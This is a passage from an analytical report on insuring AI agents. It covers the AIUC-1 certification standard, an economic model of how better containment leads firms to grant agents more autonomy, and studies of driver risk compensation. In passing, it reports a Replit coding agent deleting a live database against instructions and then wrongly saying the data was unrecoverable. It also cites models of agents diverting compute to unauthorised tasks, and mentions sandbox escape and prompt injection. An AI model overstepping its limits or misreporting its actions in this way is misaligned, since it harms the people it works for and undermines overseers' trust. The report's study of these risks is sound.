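A company can certify an agent that acts without human approval if the agent's tools are restricted and someone has set a cap. The standard does not limit how high the cap can be, so a retailer could raise its refund agent's cap from $200 to $10,000 and still comply.

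The quarterly test under requirement D004 would probably not flag a $9,000 refund either. It checks whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or makes decisions beyond its "intended scope", and the refund is within scope once the retailer has authorised refunds of up to $10,000. Requirement E004 is more useful here because the company has to decide which changes need formal approval, including adding or removing guardrails, and name a person to approve each kind. But that person works for the retailer, and the requirement does not oblige the retailer to tell its insurer about the change.

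AIUC can reasonably argue that no single cap could suit a refund agent, a coding agent and a bank's payment agent. Its response to the Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence in that example is transaction limits, records, test results and a list of approved tools, and the institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

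The same response goes beyond the standard by suggesting that firms reassess an agent after any change to its transaction authority or approval thresholds, and that they test whether staff can pause it. Under AIUC-1, a way for users to stop the agent is optional, although the standard's plans for handling failures include freezing the system as an example. An insurer could close much of this gap by naming the agent's cap in the policy and requiring notice when the retailer raises it.

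AIUC-1 is therefore mainly a standard of care. It should make an agent more likely to stay within its limits, but it lets the company choose those limits.

### How AIUC-1 compares with other standards

Insurers can also ask for evidence based on three other frameworks, which Trout and colleagues compare with AIUC-1. Four of them, including the lead author, are affiliated with AIUC. The report discloses this conflict of interest and notes that the other co-authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

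| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International Organization for Standardization | US government standards agency | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | AIUC |
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | How to manage the risks of any AI system | Security of systems built on language models | AI agents in business use |
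| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Required, with no set score | Recommended, with no set score | Required, with no set score | Required, with scores to meet each quarter |
| Invented facts ("hallucinations") | Not mentioned | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Covered by a general check on outputs | Specific safeguards and outside testing |

An ISO 42001 certificate shows an insurer that a company has policies for its AI and reviews them, but not whether, for example, the company's refund agent pays the wrong people. Its advantages are that it suits almost any organisation and needs revising only every few years. AIUC changes its standard every quarter, which makes it more current but also more burdensome.

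The NIST framework may matter most in a lawsuit, although it offers no certificate. Trout and colleagues note that US courts usually use a NIST framework, and rarely ISO's security standard, to decide whether a company's cybersecurity was reasonable, and they expect the same for AI. An insurer that must defend its policyholders in court therefore wants their records to match NIST's advice, whichever certificate they hold. A certificate will almost never decide a negligence case by itself, because courts weigh what a further precaution would have cost against the harm it would have prevented.

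STAR for AI is based on a list of controls in 18 areas. The Cloud Security Alliance updated its guidance in June 2026, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) separately covers what companies that build applications on other firms' models should do. Because the guidance focuses on security, it is more useful to a cyber insurer than to an insurer worried that an agent will make a bad decision using access it is authorized to have.

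The difference between the standards that matters most for autonomy is how they treat tool use. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, AIUC-1 is the only compliance framework the author knows of that explicitly addresses agents using tools unsafely or without authority.

### What underwriters and claims adjusters look for

A certificate cannot tell an insurer how much it stands to lose. Trout and colleagues point out that one certified agent might trade shares by itself while another summarises documents inside a law firm, with the same model and the same guardrails. They list questions that underwriters should ask to tell such cases apart:

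- Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out?
- How much human oversight does it have?
- Does it deal with customers or only with staff?
- Does it work alone or with other agents?
- How open-ended is its job?

Staff of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon helped write the list, but it is a recommendation, not a record of what insurers ask for today.

Trout and colleagues also want underwriters to see how often employees override the agent. But if a retailer's staff approved 5,000 proposed refunds and rejected none, the agent might be excellent, or the staff might be approving everything without looking. An underwriter could tell which by adding a few false claims to the queue.

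Another suggestion is to check whether the people in charge of the agents know the main precautions, such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, look up confidential information and act on it. The retailer's refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and sends money. To follow the rule, the retailer would have to remove one, most simply by having an employee approve each payment. Applied strictly, the rule would limit autonomy far more than AIUC-1 does.

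Insurers also need records when a company makes a claim, because an adjuster deciding whether the policy covers the loss has to establish what the agent did, which version was running and what it had permission to do. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require logs of tool use, test results and records of changes, so that adjusters can compare what the company did with what it told the insurer. A company that misrepresents a certificate or lets it lapse can also face a dispute over cover, as already happens in cyber insurance.

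The logs become essential if the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, an exclusion Trout and colleagues recommend for now to limit accumulation risk. Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays out $50,000. The insurer blames the model, and the retailer blames its own badly written instructions. An adjuster might try to settle this by giving the bare model the same inputs, but only if someone kept them. US courts generally expect the policyholder to prove that a loss falls within the cover and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs could hurt either side.

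AIUC-1 recommends logging an agent's activity, which provides much of this evidence. It makes it optional to record the full chain of steps, including any human approvals, and to store the records in a way that shows whether anyone has altered them.

### Customers who ask for a certificate

No law requires AIUC-1, so customers have to supply much of the pressure to get it. Sigman writes that large companies increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose suppliers, and Limebear expects AIUC-1 to appear in some buyers' security questionnaires. Both work for companies that gain when more firms adopt the standard, and neither gives figures.

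Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a developer to seek the certificate would be that buyers are asking for it, but that it could help a young company gain trust even if they aren't.

Customer pressure to get certified falls more on developers than on deployers. A company selling refund agents to fifty retailers may lose sales without a certificate. A retailer that runs an agent for its own shoppers doesn't face this pressure, because shoppers rarely ask how a shop has certified its software. The retailer's insurer would have to require certification instead, and an insurer that has never excluded AI losses has not yet had to consider doing so.

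### Objections to AIUC's role

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this the most serious problem with AIUC-1 and compares it to credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps applicants fix their weaknesses before it tests them, and some certified companies help write the standard, as ElevenLabs does for the requirements on voice agents.

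AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Rating agencies had no such stake in the debt they rated. How convincing this is depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If its policies come through Lloyd's, the insurers there presumably pay most of each claim, and AIUC would suffer mainly if those insurers stopped backing it. That could take years, while AIUC can gain an insurance customer as soon as a company passes its tests.

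The insurers have a stronger reason to care whether the tests work, and could check them by comparing claims from certified agents and similar uncertified ones. The first AIUC-backed policy began only in 2026, so they will have little to compare for some time. Kvist compares AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars, saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC is independent of the companies that build agents, but not of the business of insuring them. Underwriters Laboratories, which Kvist also cites, served many insurers. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in certification and that relying on too few assessors could become "a source of correlated false confidence".

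A second complaint is that the applicant chooses both the scope and the auditor. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a developer can decide which of its products to certify, and with which tools and data. It might certify a more restricted version than the one it sells. Sigman advises starting with the riskiest agents, but this is not a requirement. The developer also picks its auditor, and auditors competing for repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

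The technical tests partly address the worry about auditors. AIUC runs them itself, and according to the podcast with Dattani, an agent either passes thousands of attacks or does not. A lenient auditor therefore has less influence than in SOC 2, a common security report that relies on an auditor's review of a company's controls. But some requirements depend mostly on documents. For the risk of criminals using an agent for cyberattacks, the only action listed as a "should" is to supply the model provider's own test results. The audit can also be too narrow, whatever the test results. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data it covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. An insurer should do the same before it relies on a certificate.

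The third objection is that certification may lead companies to use agents more widely. ElevenLabs presents this as a benefit, saying certification and insurance help customers move from pilots to full deployment. Goldman likewise says AIUC's approach gives companies a reason to adopt agents sooner.

Wider use of an agent can reduce the wrong answers customers receive, even if the agent itself gives more of them. Suppose a retailer tries a voice agent on 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly calls. The agent gives a wrong answer on 1% of its calls, or 50, and staff do so on 0.5% of the other 95,000, or 475. After the fixes that certification requires, the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, and the retailer lets it take every call. The agent's wrong answers rise from 50 to 200 a month, but the total falls from 525 to 200.

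The objection is more convincing when the company also gives the agent new powers. A certificate based on how well an agent answers questions is weak evidence of how well it will issue refunds. If the company adds the payment tool the day after a quarterly test, its customers and insurer might rely for almost three months on results from before the agent could send money.

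## How better containment changes the autonomy a firm chooses

A company that certifies its agent, or moves it into a sandbox, makes each of the agent's actions less likely to cause a loss. It may then let the agent take more actions, or riskier ones. Whether its losses rise or fall depends on how much more autonomy it grants, as a small model can illustrate. The model's numbers don't come from a real firm, so it can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

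### A model of the choice

Let a be the autonomy of the retailer's refund agent, from 0 (an employee approves every refund) to 1 (the agent decides every refund alone). The retailer chooses a to maximise

b·a − c·a²/2 − m·a²

The first term is the staff time that autonomy saves. The second accounts for each further increase in autonomy saving less time, because the retailer hands over the tasks that save the most first. The third is the expected loss, where m is the loss rate left after containment, so better containment lowers m. Loss depends on the square of a because an agent with more autonomy makes more decisions, with more at stake in each on average. If doubling autonomy doubles both, the expected loss quadruples.

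The retailer gains from more autonomy until one more small step is worth nothing. The value of a small step is b − c·a − 2m·a. Setting this to zero gives the best level of autonomy:

a∗ = b / (c + 2m)

Putting a∗ into m·a² gives the expected loss:

m·b² / (c + 2m)²

Suppose b and c are both 100, in thousands of dollars a year. If nothing could go wrong, the retailer would choose full autonomy and save $50,000. The table shows what it chooses at different loss rates, with money in thousands of dollars.

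| Loss rate m | Autonomy | Staff savings | Expected loss | Retailer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 48.6 | 6.9 | 41.7 |

When containment halves the loss rate from 200 to 100, the expected loss rises from $8,000 to $11,100. If the retailer had kept autonomy at 0.20, the expected loss would have fallen to $4,000. But the retailer had been limiting autonomy for fear of losses, so it responds to better containment by letting the agent make more decisions. Those extra decisions add more to the expected loss than containment removes. At a loss rate of 25, the agent already does most of what the retailer wants, so better containment mainly makes existing decisions safer, and losses fall.

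Expected loss peaks where 2m equals c, which here is a loss rate of 50. At that rate, the retailer chooses half the autonomy it would choose if nothing could go wrong. Better containment raises expected loss until the retailer reaches that level of autonomy, and lowers it afterward. A retailer that starts at a loss rate of 200 has to cut it sixteenfold, to 12.5, before its expected loss falls back to the original $8,000.

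In the same way, when flights get cheaper, people who had been put off by the cost may fly so much more that they spend more on flights in total. Containment lowers the expected loss at any given level of autonomy, but the retailer may then grant the agent so much more autonomy that its total expected loss rises.

The expected loss would still rise and then fall, peaking at a loss rate of 50, if losses grew in proportion to autonomy rather than to its square. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead models the choice as the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews. Each review costs money, and each unreviewed action carries an expected harm, which grows with the unreviewed share because errors spread from one unchecked action to the next. If the basic harm per action is 80% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves about 8% of actions unreviewed. If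 better containment cuts the harm to 30%, the cheapest policy leaves 78% unreviewed, and the total expected harm rises nearly sevenfold. Further containment keeps raising the total until the agent works without any review, and reduces it after that. The book presents this as a conceptual model, and nobody has estimated its parameters.

In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a firm chooses both its security spending and how widely it deploys AI. Containment determines how much damage a breach can do, and better containment always leads the firm to deploy more. Choi uses IBM's figures on the cost of data breaches to set a damage index of 2.00 for healthcare and 0.71 for retail. Healthcare firms deploy 1.00 units of AI and retailers 2.62. Choi's formulas give expected breach damage of 2.0 in healthcare and 3.1 in retail, because retailers lose less in each breach but use far more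 AI. As containment improves and the index falls, expected damage begins to fall only once the index is below about 0.78. Like the refund example, these are calculations for imagined firms, but the pattern is the same when the firm can also buy more security.

Choi's main result is that a firm may deploy less of a more capable AI system if the system comes with wider access that the firm can't contain.

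### Partial, full and more than full offset

By granting more autonomy as containment improves, the retailer can cancel some, all or more than all of the added safety. When the loss rate falls from 25 to 10, the expected loss would fall by $6,700 if autonomy were unchanged, but the added autonomy cancels $2,500 of that reduction. When the loss rate falls from 100 to 25, the added autonomy cancels the whole reduction, and the expected loss is $11,100 at both rates. When it falls from 200 to 100, the expected loss rises.

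*Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, works out when each of these happens in a more extreme case. An AI lab decides how capable a system to deploy (C) after other people have done safety work (S). The chance that the system does not cause a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the lab thinks life without AI would be than a catastrophe.

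The lab does best by setting C equal to S − k, or to zero if S is smaller than k. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then e^−(1 − k/S), and the effect of more safety work depends on k:

| Safety work S | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |

If k is zero, safety work doesn't change the odds of a catastrophe, because the lab uses all of the added safety to build something more capable. If k is positive, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. A lab with something to lose deploys nothing while the technology is very dangerous, and safety work removes its reason to wait. Trammell points out that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Safety work lowers the risk only if k is negative, meaning the lab thinks doing without AI is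 worse than the catastrophe. Even then, the lab gives up part of the added safety for more capability.

For a company that uses an AI agent, k is roughly the value of the existing business that a disastrous failure would destroy. An established retailer has a lot to lose, so its k is positive. A start-up that will close unless its agent succeeds may have a k near zero.

These results assume that the lab can always gain by building something more capable. If the gains run out, further safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, as people expect. Suppose k is 1 and the lab gains nothing by raising C above 3. When S rises from 4 to 8, the chance of avoiding catastrophe recovers from 47% to 69%, and when S reaches 30, it is 90%. Flying followed this path. Reckless flying would save passengers little more than a few minutes and some money, so later safety work made each flight much safer.

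More than full offset therefore happens only when the user has something to lose and uses the technology much less freely than it would if safety were no concern. The retailer meets the second condition when it uses less than half the autonomy it would like. Trammell expects partial offset to be the usual result, partly because people take time to respond to added safety.

A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that AI labs were not holding back much, so they had little room to respond to safety work by taking more risk. Trammell broadly agreed, but thought this could change as systems become more dangerous. Firms that use agents may already be different. Some business leaders are slowing AI adoption because they are concerned about errors, which containment addresses. That suggests many of them would expand adoption if containment improved, though it doesn't show how far they are from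 the turning point.

The effect on autonomy also depends on the type of containment. Trammell advises looking for safety work that protects the use already planned without also making much riskier use safe. For example, a fraud checker that works only on refunds under $200 gives the retailer no reason to raise its $200 cap, but a system that can reverse any payment within a week does, because it makes every cap safer.

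### Failures that containment does not prevent

Containment works best against errors that someone anticipated. An agent may still escape through an unknown flaw in its sandbox, or a faulty update may mislead both the agent and the software that monitors it. When the retailer's loss rate falls from 200 to 100, the autonomy it chooses rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If exposure to such a failure grows with the square of autonomy, it rises to about 2.8 times its original level, and to 17 times at a loss rate of 10. If exposure grows only in proportion to autonomy, the multiples are 1.7 and 4.2.

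A careful retailer would include the rare failure in its calculation. Suppose that this failure accounts for 20 of the starting loss rate of 200 and that containment eventually prevents all other losses. The retailer then raises autonomy from 0.20 to 0.71. Its expected loss rises from $8,000 to $10,200, all of which comes from the rare failure, which used to account for $800. That could mean a 1% chance each year of losing about $1 million. In 99 years out of 100 the retailer would see no losses and might well conclude that its containment was perfect.

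In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that accidentally reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) use the case to separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm, which rises with automation. They argue that organisations spend too much on preventing failures and too little on stopping them from spreading. They estimate that a rapid kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million, if, as they assume, only 15% of failures would then have caused harm.

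Their formula for the cheapest level of automation also implies risk compensation. That level rises as failures become rarer, so a firm that follows the formula uses part of any improvement in reliability to remove human checks, which leaves fewer checks to catch the next unexpected failure.

A firm can limit the damage by taking control back when an agent starts to go wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) found that agents' errors tend to cluster. In two collections of agent records, models that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. In a simulated project where control could pass between a human and an agent, a policy that switched according to recent incidents did better than leaving either in charge throughout.

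This helps only if the failure gives some warning and someone can act on it. Yan and colleagues treat permissions and separated systems as the first line of defence, and supervision as a way to manage the remaining risk. Clustered errors also support the assumption that losses grow faster than autonomy, because one mistake has more time to cause others during a longer unsupervised run.

### Who bears the extra loss

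Higher losses don't always mean the firm has chosen badly. When the loss rate falls from 200 to 100, the retailer loses $3,100 more but saves $9,800 more in staff time. If it bears the whole loss itself, the extra autonomy is efficient. But an insurance policy that pays half of each loss encourages autonomy as much as halving the loss rate would, without making the agent any safer.

The extra autonomy can be inefficient when other people bear part of the loss. A fraud checker protects the retailer's money but does nothing for a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. Suppose customers lose 100·a² thousand dollars a year from such mistakes, however good the fraud checker is. As the checker improves and the loss rate falls, the retailer gains more, but the retailer and customers together end up worse off. At a loss rate of 200, the retailer gains $10,000 and customers lose $4,000, a combined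 gain of $6,000. At 50, customers lose $25,000, which cancels the retailer's gain. At 10, the retailer gains $41,700 and customers lose $69,400, a combined loss of $27,700.

The result changes if containment also protects customers. Suppose customers always lose exactly as much as the retailer. Their losses still rise at first, from $8,000 to $11,100 to $12,500, but the combined gain also rises, from $2,000 to $5,600 to $12,500. Customers could reasonably complain, but the retailer could compensate them and still be better off.

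Choi also finds that firms deploy more AI than is best for society when breaches harm outsiders. In the model, a financial firm whose breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84. A regulator who could limit deployment but not improve the firm's security would choose 0.26.

Sometimes the outsiders are other firms that use agents. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks. The more they divert in total, the higher the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm is too small to affect that chance noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. In the simplest version of the model, firms therefore buy too much AI capacity, but in an example with two industries, one industry buys too little.

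Pinter also finds that higher wages cancel part of the benefit of checking, separately from any change in the autonomy firms choose. When every firm spends more on checking its agents, the agents do more useful work and firms compete harder for the employees who work alongside them. Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable, so agents that care partly about profit have less reason to do it. A coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off, but a single firm has little reason to start one.

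### Safety spending along the supply chain

The retailer can also respond to a safer agent by spending less on its own containment. Trammell calls this crowding out, to distinguish it from using the agent more dangerously. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies crowding out when one model provider serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in making its model safe, and each firm then decides how much to add.

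In the model, each firm wants a certain total level of safety and buys whatever part of it the provider doesn't supply. Suppose a retailer wants 100 units. If the provider supplies 30, the retailer adds 70, and if the provider supplies 60, the retailer adds 40. The total stays at 100 unless the provider alone supplies more than that. The provider's investment therefore never lowers total safety, but up to 100 units it saves the retailer money without making the total any higher.

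Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and doesn't let firms decide how much the AI may do alone. If the retailer could also change its agent's autonomy, its losses could change even if the level of safety stayed constant. For example, it could use the money it saved on containment to connect the agent to more systems.

The provider may also invest less in safety than its customers would collectively like, because a safer model benefits every firm that uses it but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

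### Competition

Competition can increase or reduce the risks that firms take. In Tsoy's model, a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But competition also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for, so total investment in safety can fall.

A race rewards speed instead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI developers that each want to finish first but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In one illustrative scenario, three racing labs finish a dangerous final stretch of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Audits of the labs' safety work can lower the danger in this model, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. In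 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

Retailers are not racing for a single prize, and they bear many of their own losses, so Tsoy's model probably describes them better. But if rivals automate and cut their prices, a retailer may gain more from each step of autonomy. Raising b from 100 to 150 in the refund model to reflect this lifts autonomy from 0.20 to 0.30 at a loss rate of 200, and the expected loss from $8,000 to $18,000. Expected losses still start to fall once containment cuts the loss rate to 50, but they are higher until then.

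### Misjudged containment

The examples so far assume that the retailer knows how well its containment works. If a new safeguard has no effect but the retailer believes it has halved the loss rate from 200 to 100, the retailer raises autonomy to 0.33 and its expected loss rises to $22,200. Its net gain falls from $10,000 to $5,600, so it would have been better off without the safeguard.

Underestimating a safety improvement reduces losses. If the loss rate falls to 100 and the retailer doesn't notice, autonomy stays at 0.20 and the expected loss halves to $4,000. Trammell therefore suggests favouring safety work that people underestimate, though a firm would rarely pay for a safeguard it thought was weak. Misjudgement doesn't always make the offset larger. A firm that always thinks its agent is twice as safe as it is takes more risk throughout, but added safety can still move its losses in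 the same direction as it would if the firm judged the risk correctly.

Firms can easily overrate containment that depends on the agent's cooperation. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the database couldn't be recovered. Instructing an agent not to do something is much weaker containment than withholding the permission to do it. A firm that treats the two as equal will grant more autonomy than it otherwise would.

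### Fixed permission levels

Firms usually choose from a few autonomy settings. Srivastava and Sah use three settings for decision authority: a person decides, a person approves, or the system decides. Suppose the retailer can choose only autonomy levels of 0.20, 0.50 or 1.00. The table compares this with a free choice of any level and gives expected losses in thousands of dollars.

| Loss rate m | Autonomy, free choice | Expected loss | Autonomy, three settings | Expected loss |
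|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 11.1 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 11.1 | 0.50 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

When the retailer chooses among fixed autonomy settings, better containment lowers its losses until moving up a level becomes worthwhile, and then losses jump. At a loss rate of about 93, the retailer raises autonomy from 0.20 to 0.50, and its expected loss rises from $3,700 to $23,200. The measured offset to a safeguard's benefit would therefore be zero just before such a move and very large just after it.

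Who controls the settings matters as much as how many there are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes software that allows, reviews or denies each action an agent proposes, using limits set by a governance council rather than developers. In its example, every order, payment and deletion is refused or sent to a person because it can't be reversed. A better fraud checker would not give the agent more autonomy until the council revised its limits. But the book also recommends setting those limits by comparing expected harm with the cost of review, and a council that did this after each improvement would again offset the improvement with more autonomy.

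Some firms limit the risk an agent may pose but set no separate limit on its autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) advises regulated firms that restricting what an agent can do, for example by revoking its access to some tools, may let them reduce human oversight and still comply. Under a fixed risk limit, a firm can raise autonomy until the added risk fully offsets the reduction from containment. If the retailer's rule were to keep its expected ordinary loss at $8,000, cutting the loss rate from 200 to 50 would let it double autonomy from 0.20 to 0.40. Doubling autonomy would also quadruple its exposure to a failure that containment doesn't prevent.

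## What studies of risk compensation have found

For fifty years, economists and road-safety researchers have measured how much of a safety improvement people offset by behaving more dangerously. Most studied drivers, because governments count road deaths and new safety equipment arrived on known dates. Estimates range from almost none of the improvement to more than all of it.

### Peltzman and the first car safety rules

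In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated from earlier trends how many people would have died without the rules, and reported in 1975 that the actual number was about the same. The result he stated most confidently was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). In his account, fewer occupants died but more people outside the cars did, because drivers took more risks. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious and calls the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

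Critics soon attacked Peltzman's method. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, contrasted the result with several studies in which the same equipment had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Peltzman had used national trends in deaths, incomes and other variables, so anything else that changed in the late 1960s could look like an effect of the rules. For example, motorcycling was growing rapidly, and researchers usually count motorcyclists among the people outside cars. As Graham and Garber (1984) noted in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, researchers who thought the rules had failed were inferring that safer cars led to more dangerous driving.

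National totals also don't show who buys the safer cars. If careful drivers buy them first, a drop in accidents may be attributed to the equipment when those drivers would have avoided the accidents anyway. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, therefore followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking in a skid. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with these devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips.

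That conclusion rests on little evidence, since their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a 70% cut to a 30% rise. Government engineers had predicted a 20% cut in injuries if nobody changed how they drove. The estimate is therefore consistent with riskier driving offsetting none of the airbags' benefit or all of it. They acknowledge the wide range in a footnote.

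### Anti-lock brakes in taxis

A better design is to assign the equipment at random, as researchers did in Munich when they put taxi drivers in cabs with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, describes the result. Another German researcher had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The cabs with ABS had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no net change. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans judges that ABS did reduce harm, though by less than expected.

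The researchers also recorded how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways in which drivers used up the added safety, among them paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, also found from individual accident reports that a safer driving environment went with both more aggressive and more inattentive driving.

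Two other studies of ABS had different results. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) used video of 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and found that cabs with ABS followed the car ahead more closely but went no faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent people six instrumented cars for two months, one month with ABS and one without, and found no significant change in how they drove. The Oslo study did not assign ABS at random, and a month may be too short for the American drivers to have learned what ABS could do. The Munich study is the strongest of the three, but it covers professional drivers in one city.

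### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing data has much less noise than road data. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that racing let him watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars changed. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers in races run by NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that a 10% safer car led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more crashes, each 10% less likely to injure someone, injuries still fall by about 8%, so the extra recklessness offsets roughly a fifth of the improvement.

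Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) studied a later rule. Their data, unlike Sobel and Nesbit's, cover the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains the driver's head and neck (*More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, 2009). They found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, but drivers became much safer. Building Speed noted in 2015 that nobody had died racing in NASCAR's top three series since 2001, the year NASCAR made head restraints compulsory. NASCAR was also changing its barriers and cars in those years, so the device may not account for all of these changes.

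*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers seem to have offset the full safety benefit by taking more risks.

### Seat-belt laws

The best evidence against large offsets comes from seat belts. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data on belt use and traffic deaths in every US state from 1983 to 1997, a period in which all but one state adopted a belt law. Belts protect only people inside the car, so if they make drivers careless, deaths outside the car should rise with belt use.

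States with higher seat belt use had more deaths among non-occupants, a pattern that had persuaded some earlier researchers that belted drivers take more risks. But people are also more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer non-occupant deaths. When they looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, the association was too small to distinguish from zero. The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by about 22 points where they could stop people for the belt alone.

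Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. They also found that the stricter laws cut occupants' deaths, by 5% to 9%, and mostly found no effect on deaths outside the car. The one exception was that, when they weighted states by population, a switch from the weaker to the stricter kind of law was associated with more such deaths in three of their four models.

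Counting deaths outside the car can also miss extra risk-taking that harms only the people inside it. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. Some of the gap could come from belted drivers taking more risks with their own safety. It could equally arise because the least careful drivers, who would benefit most from belts, are the last to wear them.

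A bigger limitation is that both teams divide deaths by miles driven, so they don't count extra deaths that occur because safer cars lead people to drive further. Evans reports that the US death rate per mile was about ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Yet annual road deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 47,000 over that period, by the government's count, because Americans drove some 37 times as far. Higher incomes and better roads explain much of the increase in driving, and safety probably explains only a little. Even so, the limitation matters for AI agents, because seat belt studies measure how carefully people drive, while an agent's autonomy is mostly a matter of how much it does.

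### Car insurance and monitored driving

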